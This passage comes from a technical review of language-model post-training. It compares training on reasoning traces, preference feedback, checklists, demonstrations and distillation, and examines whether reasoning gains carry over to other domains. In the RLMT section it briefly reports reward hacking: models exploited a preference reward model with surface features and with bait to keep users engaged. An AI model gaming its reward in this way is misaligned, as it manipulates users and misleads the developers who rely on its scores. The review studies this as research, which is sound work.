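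Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped writing traces on chemistry questions entirely, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Judged by accuracy alone, the training would have looked successful. The effect also spread to other subjects. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B could still reason well but did so less often, writing a complete trace for only 60% of problems. It answered 98% of those correctly but only 80% of all problems, which implies an accuracy of about 53% on problems without a complete trace.

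Much of the problem in this case came from the loss. Some training formats put an empty trace before each response, and ordinary fine-tuning then trains the model to leave the trace empty. Twist and colleagues excluded the empty trace from the loss, so the model still learned the responses without being trained to skip its reasoning. This preserved most of Qwen3-8B's and Nemotron-7B's reasoning on mathematics and code, and much more of it on chemistry. It worked less well for Olmo-3-7B, which mostly started traces without finishing them. Counting traces also doesn't show whether the answers depend on them.

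On harder tasks, leaving out the reasoning can also keep a model from getting the answers right. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes training a model on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule for transforming coloured grids. After training on 37,201 examples that contained only answers, the model scored 2.08%. It had scored 1.5% before this training, with its reasoning turned off. Even after further training on answers alone, it could not solve nine test grids from puzzles in its training data. The team then switched to training on the model's own successful traces.

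### TraceForge

Another remedy is to generate the missing reasoning traces. Some AI companies hide their models' full reasoning, so developers who want to train on those models' answers lack the reasoning behind them, as do developers who have only an expert's conclusions. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trains a generator to write the missing reasoning in the style of the student's own model family.

The generator first trains on 10,000 conversations with a Qwen model. It learns to reproduce the reasoning trace that came before each answer, given the conversation and the answer. A critic learns to distinguish real Qwen traces from generated ones, and the two train against each other for five rounds. The generator then writes several possible traces for a different model's answer, and the critic picks the one that looks most like Qwen's.

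Wang tested the method on 5,000 coding examples generated by Anthropic's Fable 5, with Qwen3.5-9B-Base as the student. After training on Fable 5's own reasoning traces, the student scored 64.6% on HumanEval+ and 52.4% on MBPP+, two coding tests. It scored 68.3% and 59.5% when Wang replaced those traces with ones in Qwen's style but kept Fable 5's answers.

This comparison isolates the effect of the trace, but it uses one training run per condition. The gain on HumanEval+ is six problems out of 164, and partway through training, the student trained on Fable 5's traces was ahead by ten points. Wang's paper also promotes a data service based on the method.

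A third student trained on both the traces and the answers of Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest Qwen model that Wang could use. It scored only 47.0% and 24.6%, although the traces were in the Qwen family's own style. Because the answers also differed, this result doesn't refute the idea that familiar traces are easier to learn from, but it does show that familiarity can't make up for everything else in the training text.

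In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that the same traces can help one student model and harm another. They trained several reasoning models on 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Three models that had already learned from R1's output improved, the largest from 51.6% to 57.2% on average across five mathematics tests. Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 59.3% to 51.4%. But it was also the strongest model at the start, so it may simply have had less to learn from R1.

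TraceForge and DAIL both generate reasoning with access to the answer, so both can produce forced justifications. DAIL penalises these, but TraceForge's critic checks only whether a trace looks like Qwen's. Neither TraceForge nor *Hint Tuning* involves human reasoning, but their results are relevant because they show that a strong model's traces can also be hard for another model to learn from. This makes it less likely that human text fails only because people wrote it.

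### Where the fault lies

There is little evidence that human reasoning itself is the problem. Paraphrased human solutions were the best training text for Gemma-2-9B. DAIL worked when the model had the expert's full solution, while an earlier method failed when the model had only the answer. Both results suggest that experts' solutions contain something useful that the models didn't produce on their own.

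More of the problem seems to come from how people write their reasoning down. They skip steps, present conclusions first and use wording that the model would not. Paraphrasing and expanding the reasoning change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which matters most.

The loss makes the problem worse by treating every surprising token alike. Changing the loss prevented much of the collapse that Twist and colleagues observed and added a little to DAIL's gains. But the loss comparisons that Mendes and colleagues report use expanded solutions, so they don't show how much a model could learn from the experts' original text with a better loss.

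None of these experiments trained a model on a verbatim recording of an expert at work. A recording would keep the order in which the expert worked things out and some of the wrong turns, but its wording might be even further from a model's usual prose than the wording of a polished solution. The fragmentary remarks that Borchers and colleagues studied are very unlike that prose.

### An experiment that could settle it

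Researchers could record experts thinking aloud as they solve several hundred problems, then have the same experts write up their solutions. They could then train copies of one current reasoning model on the transcripts, the write-ups, the model's expansions of each, and the model's own attempts at the same problems. The datasets should cover the same problems and contain about the same number of tokens. Researchers should train on each dataset several times with the ordinary loss and several times with a loss like DAIL's.

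If the model learned more from the transcripts than from the write-ups, that would show writing up a solution loses something valuable. If it learned from the expanded transcripts but not the raw ones, the problem would be the raw transcripts' form rather than the experts' reasoning. If it learned from the raw transcripts only under the new loss, that would suggest the loss had been the problem. If it learned no more from the expanded transcripts than from its own attempts, the experts' reasoning would have little to add.

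A problem that a 7-billion-parameter model can't solve may be easy for a current model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved about 80% of the AIME problems from 2024. The experiment therefore needs tasks on which the experts still do better than the model, and these may lie outside competition mathematics.

Collecting the recordings would be relatively inexpensive. Mendes and colleagues estimate that an expert solution to a very hard problem could cost $1,000 or more. At $1,000 each, 400 solutions would cost $400,000, about a tenth of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day. Automated coding like that of Wurgaft and colleagues would keep the cost of analysing the recordings low.

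Researchers should also give the untrained model each transcript in its prompt and test whether it can then solve a closely related problem. If it can't, it may lack knowledge that the expert relied on, in which case a failure to learn from the transcript would be weak evidence about how the expert reasoned or wrote.

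## Do the alternatives outperform preference training on the same task?

Even if models can learn from experts' reasoning, preference feedback may improve them more for the same cost. Testing this requires comparing the methods on the same task, but many published comparisons change several things at once.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a fair comparison, both methods start from copies of the same model, use the same prompts and about the same amount of computation, and are tuned with equal care. Spending on human labour should also be equal. Using the same number of examples doesn't ensure this, because a doctor might need a minute to choose between two diagnoses and an hour to write one up. The evaluation also shouldn't favour either method. A model trained on preferences has an advantage when readers pick the answer they like better, and a model trained on a checklist has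 one when the test counts how many instructions an answer followed.

Two studies meet many of these conditions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) trains the same model on the same prompts with the same algorithm and changes only the source of the scores, although some sources need far more computation than others. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) also holds the human labels fixed, but it compares two ways of training on preferences rather than preference training with an alternative.

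### Checklists and reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues made checklists, each a set of yes-or-no questions about a single request, for 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each request, they gave the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answers of varying quality. The model then wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight.

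The smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then wrote two answers to each request. The large model scored both answers 25 times on every item, and a program also checked some items, such as whether a certain word appeared. The answer with the higher weighted average became the winner of a pair for DPO. For comparison, two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, picked the winners instead.

| Source of the scores | FollowBench, all constraints met | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
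|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4% | 72.5% | 78.1% | 51.3% | 36.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5% | 68.0% | 82.0% | 55.1% | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4% | 70.2% | 83.5% | 50.8% | 38.1% |
| Checklists | 75.3% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 54.6% | 37.1% |

Which method does best depends on whether the test measures instruction following or a judge's preference. Checklists did best on the first three tests, which measure how well answers follow explicit instructions. On FollowBench and IFEval, the reward models made the model worse than it was before training. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4. Skywork did clearly better than checklists on AlpacaEval and about equally well on Arena-Hard.

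The checklists themselves contributed to the gain, beyond the size of the judge. When the same 72-billion-parameter model scored answers without a checklist, the trained model reached only 76.1% on InFoBench, below its starting score. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0. Skywork distinguished these two answers, but it gave scores of 33 and 8 to two good sentences containing the word "dense".

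Checklists also have drawbacks. Scoring the answers took about four days on eight high-end GPUs, while training took three hours. Early models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so Viswanathan and colleagues gave every checklist an item requiring a direct response. In pairs of answers about safety, checklists picked the preferred answer 71% of the time, compared with 93% for Skywork.

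The starting model matters too. When training began from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, checklists reached 51.7% on FollowBench, and ordinary SFT on WildChat reached 55.8%.

### Adding reasoning to a preference reward

In RLVR, unlike RLHF, an automatic check supplies the reward and the model usually reasons in writing before it answers. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) introduce RLMT, in which a model writes a reasoning trace and then an answer, but a reward model trained on preferences scores the answer. For each RLMT model, they also train one the same way without the traces.

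Models that wrote traces scored higher in all six pairs. With the GRPO algorithm, traces raised the average score on three chat tests from 35.8 to 44.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 31.8 to 39.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the other four pairs, the gains were three to six points. Language models graded these tests, but human evaluators also favoured a Llama model with traces over its counterpart without them. The comparisons don't control for computation, and models that write traces use more of it for each answer.

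The choice of reward model mattered even more. With traces, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.0 on the chat tests when a newer Skywork model supplied the reward and 14.8 when ArmoRM did. The traces added about six points with either reward model. An alternative may therefore beat preference training with one reward model but not with another, and a poor result with ArmoRM is weak evidence about preference feedback in general.

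Bhaskar and colleagues also compare RLMT with public models trained to reason about mathematics. Across the chat tests and a creative-writing test, four RLMT models averaged between 42.4 and 54.1, and the mathematical models between 8.2 and 37.4. The models had trained on different prompts, and some had learned by imitating reasoning traces instead of from a check, so this isn't a fair test of the two criteria. Developers can't simply run RLVR on the same prompts, because an ordinary chat request has no answer key. But they can combine the two rewards, and training on equal numbers of chat and mathematics prompts improved performance on both.

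Models could still exploit the preference reward. Those without traces learned surface features that raised their scores, such as bulleted lists, while those with traces found subtler ones, including bait to keep the user engaged.

### Four demonstrations or 500 comparisons

A few examples may teach a model one person's writing style better than hundreds of judgements. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten demonstrations. DITTO first fine-tunes a model on the demonstrations, then has the model write its own answers to the same prompts. It treats each demonstration as better than any of the model's answers, and later answers as better than earlier ones. DPO then trains the model on the resulting pairs, and the model writes new answers as it improves.

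In a study with 16 participants, each person wrote four sample emails and later judged new ones without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, and SFT on the same sample emails won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the sample emails in its prompt and 46.9% with instructions the participants wrote. Because the judges had written the samples, they were well placed to say whether the new emails matched what they wanted.

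The direct comparison with preference feedback is much smaller. One member of the research team wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of answers from Mistral 7B, the model they were training. DPO on the 500 pairs brought the model no closer to DITTO's performance. Even when a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations wrote the answers, matching DITTO would have taken more than 500 comparisons. Choosing between two generic emails reveals little about how a person writes if neither sounds like them.

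DITTO assumes that the demonstration is always better than the model's own output. This is reasonable for personal style but less so for puzzles with several correct solutions, where Cai and colleagues found that training on pairs of this kind lowered accuracy from one round to the next.

### What each stage added to Olmo 3

Developers can also apply several criteria in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open language models, describes a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters that went through three stages of post-training. The first was SFT on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The second was DPO on 200,000 pairs. The third was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, in which programs scored mathematics, code and instruction-following, and a judge model scored general chat.

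| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

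DPO produced nearly all of the gain after SFT in coding and most of it in chat, while reinforcement learning produced all of the gain in instruction following. In a separate experiment, the developers skipped stages to measure what each contributed. The average over ten tests was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. Each figure comes from one run, but the model seems to learn partly different things from the two stages.

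Qwen3-32B wrote the winning answer in every DPO pair, and the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the losing one. Nobody compared the answers, so these results are not evidence for human preference feedback. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that a related version of Olmo 3, which answers without a reasoning trace, also trained on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

On the same pairs, SFT on the winners alone lowered an early version's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the winners and losers together raised it to 72.9. The developers suspect that the winners were no better than the text the model had already learned from, so it gained nothing from copying them. The contrast between winners and losers could still help. For example, if winners usually include an arithmetic check and losers usually don't, DPO pushes the model toward checking, even if its answers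 are already as good as the winners.

### Training on the model's own attempts

Comparisons of RLVR with DPO often mix two differences. RLVR gets its feedback from a check instead of preferences, and it also samples new attempts throughout training, while ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs that other models may have written. Swamy and colleagues isolate the second difference using human comparisons of short summaries.

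One model was trained with DPO directly on human comparisons of summaries. For the second, a reward model was fitted to the same comparisons and used to score 25 summaries of each text written by the policy. The highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a new pair for DPO. GPT-4o judged the second method better, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across the amounts of human data tested.

In theory, training through a reward model should have no advantage over training directly on preference comparisons. The reward model learns from the same comparisons, so its scores contain no new information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods reach the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new pairs barely helped, so the benefit didn't come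 simply from more data.

Their explanation is that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one. To recognise a good route through a maze, one needs to know only that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To find such a route, one needs to know which way to turn at every junction. The same difference appears in the mathematics. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is a possible next token, then with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model, the best policy is

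$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

A reward model has to learn only $r(y)$, the score of a finished answer. DPO trains the policy directly, so it has to learn $Q$, which depends on every way the answer could continue. If the simpler function takes fewer examples to learn, it makes sense to learn it first and then use reinforcement learning to train the policy.

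If this argument is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which leave far fewer possible continuations to sum over, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. It vanished when they rewarded summaries for sharing words with a particular human-written one. Checking then requires knowing the text of that summary, and a model that knows the text can simply write it. Both results support the explanation, although the models were small and GPT-4o, not people, supplied the preferences for the two-word summaries.

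Other experiments also favour fresh attempts. When Shaikh and colleagues had DITTO's model write all its answers at the start instead of throughout training, its win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. But the source of the signal matters too. Bhaskar and colleagues trained all their models on fresh attempts, and the results still differed widely depending on the reward model. An automatic check also provides new information about each attempt, which a reward model fitted to old comparisons does not. If judging a difficult diagnosis takes nearly as much expertise as making it, reinforcement learning on a learned reward may gain little, while a check against the confirmed diagnosis could still help.

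### Correcting the model's own attempts

On-policy distillation replaces the single reward for an answer with a teacher model's score for each token. In the most common version, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the calculation uses only the token the student actually wrote. That token's reward is

$$\log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

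where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. If the student gave the token a 50% probability and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is $\log(0.05/0.5) = -2.3$. If the student gave it 40% and the teacher gives it 80%, the reward is +0.7. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) shows that adding up these rewards over a whole answer turns distillation into a reinforcement learning problem.

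In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, when the correct answer was zero because they melt. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. The company raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 in about 150 training steps. Extrapolating from a trend, it estimates that further SFT on a teacher's text would take 9 to 30 times as much compute for the same gain.

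A high-scoring teacher isn't always enough for on-policy distillation to work. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher and student must have compatible reasoning patterns, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training.

The idea goes back to DAgger, a 2011 method that limits compounding errors by having an expert correct the learner in the situations it reaches. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, adapt it to language models. Their "expert" is usually the model itself with extra information, such as an error message or a correct solution, in its prompt. Their method, DistIL, minimises

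$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})}\big[\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\right]$$

Here $f$ is the extra information. At each point in the student's attempt, the loss falls when the student gives more probability to the token $v$ that the expert would write next. Ordinary on-policy distillation instead scores the token the student wrote.

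This difference can determine whether a single update helps. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.5 and a bad one 0. The student gives them probabilities of 5%, 60% and 35%, for an average of 0.35. The expert gives them 50%, 1% and 49%, for an average of 0.505. The two differ most on the mediocre answer, so a small step of ordinary distillation mainly lowers that answer's probability, and much of the lost probability goes to the bad answer. The student's probabilities could become about 8%, 48% and 44%, which would lower its average to 0.32. A step of similar size under DistIL moves all three probabilities a tenth of the way to the expert's, which raises the average to about 0.37.

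In this example, ordinary distillation would still eventually reach the expert's policy, because the expert stays the same. But when the expert is a copy of the student with extra information, if the student gets worse, the expert may also be worse in the next round.

Agrawal and colleagues report that DistIL outperformed GRPO and two earlier self-distillation methods in science, coding and mathematics. They also argue that training should credit an early token for its effect on later ones, and prove that ignoring this effect can lead to a worse policy. Thinking Machines tried taking later tokens into account and saw no improvement, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

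DistIL needs only samples of what the expert would write, not the expert's probabilities, so a person could be the expert. A doctor could read the model's argument about Still's disease up to the point where it misjudges the rash, then write the next step. Each correction would address a mistake the model actually makes. The published experiments compare DistIL with other reinforcement learning and distillation methods, so they don't show whether an hour of writing corrections improves a model more than an hour of making preference comparisons.

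### The best method by type of task

For general chat, the best results here come from a strong preference-trained reward model, particularly when the model reasons before it answers. Part of this lead arises because the tests mostly measure what a judge prefers, so it is weaker evidence that the answers are true.

Checklists and programs do better than preference training on requests with explicit requirements, where reward models can even make a model less likely to follow instructions. For imitating one person's style, a few demonstrations appear to take less effort to collect than hundreds of comparisons, though the direct evidence comes from a single annotator.

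In mathematics and coding, developers who have a reliable way to check answers have little reason to pay people to compare them. Olmo 3 shows that training on pairs of answers can still help in these subjects, but people didn't judge those pairs. It therefore can't show how training on human preferences would compare with training with a check on the same problems.

The answer is least certain for tasks that take expertise and have no simple check, such as advising a patient or writing a poem. RARO beat a form of DPO on poetry, but people didn't choose the preferred poems in the DPO pairs. Gunjal and colleagues showed that rubrics beat scores a judge model gave without them on medical questions, but that comparison didn't involve human preferences either.

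To compare the methods fairly, researchers could pay similar groups of doctors for the same number of hours, with one group comparing answers, another writing rubrics and a third correcting a model's attempts. They would then train copies of one model on each kind of feedback, using fresh attempts for every copy. Other doctors would grade the results without knowing which method produced them, and researchers would use cases with a confirmed diagnosis to check whether the answers these doctors liked were also correct.

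## Do gains in reasoning carry over to other domains?

Developers who train a model on mathematics usually want it to improve at other tasks too, such as coding, planning or diagnosis. Programs can easily check mathematical answers but not most other work, so this training is far more useful if the gains carry over. In 2025 many researchers came to believe that this depends on the training method. They held that reinforcement learning produces skills that transfer to new tasks, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly teaches a model to reproduce its examples.

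Later experiments support the weaker claim that reinforcement learning usually does less damage than imitation to a model's other abilities. But imitation can transfer as well if the examples are good and training lasts long enough, and reinforcement learning sometimes makes a model worse at tasks it wasn't trained on.

### Changing the rules of a game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) supplied the slogan for this claim in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the current rule. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones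 such as "slightly left". Other tests kept the rules but changed the cards' colour or the city where the model navigated.

Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The rows on directions count correct steps rather than completed routes.

| Change between training and test | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
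|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Type of directions, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Type of directions, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The starting model could already use relative directions, so the fall to 1.3% probably means that SFT taught it to answer with compass directions whatever the prompt required. Reinforcement learning avoided this, but its gains on new card values were small. They also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. The gain was about half a percentage point with one round of checking and six points with ten rounds.

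In Chu and colleagues' card game experiment, reinforcement learning still depended on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When they skipped SFT, every reinforcement learning run failed because the model wrote rambling answers that the checker couldn't score. When they started from a model with too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rules.

The training examples may have been as much of a problem as the method. If the rule never changes during training, a model can ignore it and do just as well in training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) used the same card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. SFT on examples with varied instructions and written-out reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning.

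### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects, a much larger change than a new rule for a familiar game. They first compared more than 20 public reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning carried more of their mathematical gains over to other tasks. But these models also differed in their data and starting points.

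Huan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, including its reasoning traces, and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 13.0% to 52.0% with SFT and to 55.7% with reinforcement learning. Both copies also improved on science questions. In coding, however, SFT lowered the score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6%. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, SFT lowered the score from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 70.0%.

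SFT also changed much more of the model's writing than reinforcement learning did. In reply to a request for a resignation email, the reinforcement learning model wrote 14 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. The SFT model wrote 158, many of them words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are typical of solving a hard problem.

The individual scores are a better guide than the study's summary measure, the Transferability Index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. Another copy, fine-tuned on solutions without reasoning traces, scored +741 for transfer to other reasoning tasks, compared with +80 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning. The +741 comes from a planning test, ACPBench, on which the base model scored only 10.7%, so a rise to 69.3% counts as a gain of about 550%. Dividing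 by the copy's small improvement in mathematics inflates the index further.

### Verified proofs

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the amount of training more closely. It used generated logic problems in which a model reads a list of facts and rules and decides which of four statements follows. For example, if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, and anything with both properties is a mammal, then Alice is a mammal. The actual problems used made-up words, so the model couldn't rely on what it knew about animals.

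Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning run used about 200,000 attempts by Qwen3-4B. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model in two passes over 100,000 proofs that a logic program had verified. Two further reinforcement learning runs gave rewards unrelated to correctness, one for any answer in the required format and the other at random. They then tested all the models on eight public benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering mainly science.

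| Training | New logic problems of the same kind | Average on eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| SFT on verified proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the best results on the training task but halved the average score in other domains. The benefit of reinforcement learning came from rewarding correct answers, since training on the same problems with random rewards or rewards for format alone did not help.

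The kind of logic in the training problems also mattered. With problems of similar depth, training on simple "if–then" rules raised the average score outside the training domain by only half a point, while adding "and", "or", "not" and "for all" raised it by eight.

The SFT result is limited evidence about imitation for two reasons. First, the SFT model scored only 9.2% on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, so the score doesn't measure how much science it had forgotten. Second, the proofs it was trained on contained only the finished argument, not the search for it, so the experiment compares copying finished proofs with learning to search for them. In correct answers, the SFT model made about 7 logical assertions on average, while the reinforcement learning model made about 50.

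### Imitating the search

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that traces with trial and error transfer much better. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 solutions to Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle on which Cai and colleagues tested RARO. The traces came from Qwen3-32B and included failed attempts, checks and changes of approach. The model's score rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on competition mathematics problems, from 37.5% to 43.8% in coding and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Countdown contains no programming or science, so the model must have gained from the way problems are worked through in the traces. However, its score for following instructions fell by three points. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but weaker at reasoning, barely improved in mathematics.

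A model trained on mathematics can get worse at other tasks early in training and recover later. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on long traces for 20,480 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model showed the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and losses in following instructions. After eight passes, it was better at both than before training. Its IFEval score, which measures instruction following, rose from 64.2% to 68.9%, and it reached 55.1% on coding and 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers full of unproductive attempts, but its later answers were shorter and more accurate.

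Good examples and a capable model were also necessary. Training on human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered the coding score from 37.5% to 20.4% and the IFEval score to 52.8%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing even from the good traces. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. But the total computation differed, and they do not treat this as evidence that SFT is better in general.

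Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, suggest that reinforcement learning carries over better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it uses more data. Their reinforcement learning runs used eight attempts at every problem, while a typical SFT dataset has one solution per problem. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8% to 43.8%, and SFT with one solution per problem did worse. SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning when it used about 138,000 solutions, matching the number of attempts, even though about 98,000 of them ended in wrong answers. They found that larger datasets contain more rare solution methods, which the model then used more often on other tests.

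Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the best mixture of solutions did better than reinforcement learning. However, 90% of that mixture came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. The result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but a developer would still have to run reinforcement learning first.

### The same mathematics, different side effects

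Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, question the other half of the slogan. They trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had collected. Each cell below gives percentages for the base model, the model trained by SFT on reasoning traces, and the model trained by reinforcement learning, in that order.

| Test | Huan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
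|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0, 52.0, 55.7 | 14.3, 63.0, 33.1 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6, 55.9, 57.7 | 42.4, 56.1, 47.3 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7, 21.9, 40.6 | 29.4, 18.8, 35.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7, 68.6, 65.4 | 54.3, 61.8, 66.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2, 42.3, 70.0 | 66.2, 22.0, 59.6 |
| Spotting false claims (HaluEval) | 35.7, 2.3, 40.7 | 35.8, 0.0, 29.1 |

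In both studies, SFT damaged coding and instruction following much more than reinforcement learning did. Their other results mostly disagree. In the newer study, SFT beat reinforcement learning by nine points on GPQA-Diamond but scored zero on another science test. Reinforcement learning in that study made the model worse at following instructions and spotting false claims.

Some of these numbers measure the form of an answer more than its content. The untrained model scored 10.7% on the planning test in one study and 54.3% in the other, so much of the first study's apparent gain must come from how the researchers ran the test. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get half right. The SFT models scored near zero because they almost never gave an answer the test would accept, and that may be much easier to fix than lost knowledge. The newer SFT run also lasted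 only one and a half passes through the data. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, a model at that stage might not yet have recovered.

Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, on the same mathematics. After reinforcement learning, Gemma's and Qwen's scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, though some of the changes were tiny. On a test of how accurately the models call software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. In planning, Qwen's score rose by 12 points and Gemma's fell by 4. SFT made Gemma worse on all 14 tests and Qwen worse on 10.

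Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, while Qwen had only been pretrained, so Gemma had more ability to lose. Qwen3-32B wrote the demonstrations, so they were probably more familiar to Qwen. Even so, the results show that reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't always improve a model's general abilities.

### A theory of strategies

To explain these differences, Cheng and colleagues treat reasoning as two steps. A model first chooses a strategy, such as trying every case or simplifying an equation, and then carries it out. Rewarding a strategy on a training problem also makes the model more likely to use it on new problems that it represents in a similar way, whether or not the strategy works there.

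Let $\pi_0$ be the probabilities with which the model chooses strategies before training. Let $S$ be the set of strategies that training favours, and $M$ the set that work on the new task. If a working strategy always leads to a right answer, the model's chance of success after reinforcement learning is

$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Training removes the strategies outside $S$ and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Suppose a model chooses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training rewards A and B equally. After training, it chooses A with probability $0.6/0.9 = 0.67$, B with probability 0.33, and never C. If it had instead learned from demonstrations that all used A, it would always choose A.

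| Strategies that work on the new task | Success before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT on demonstrations of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Only C | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

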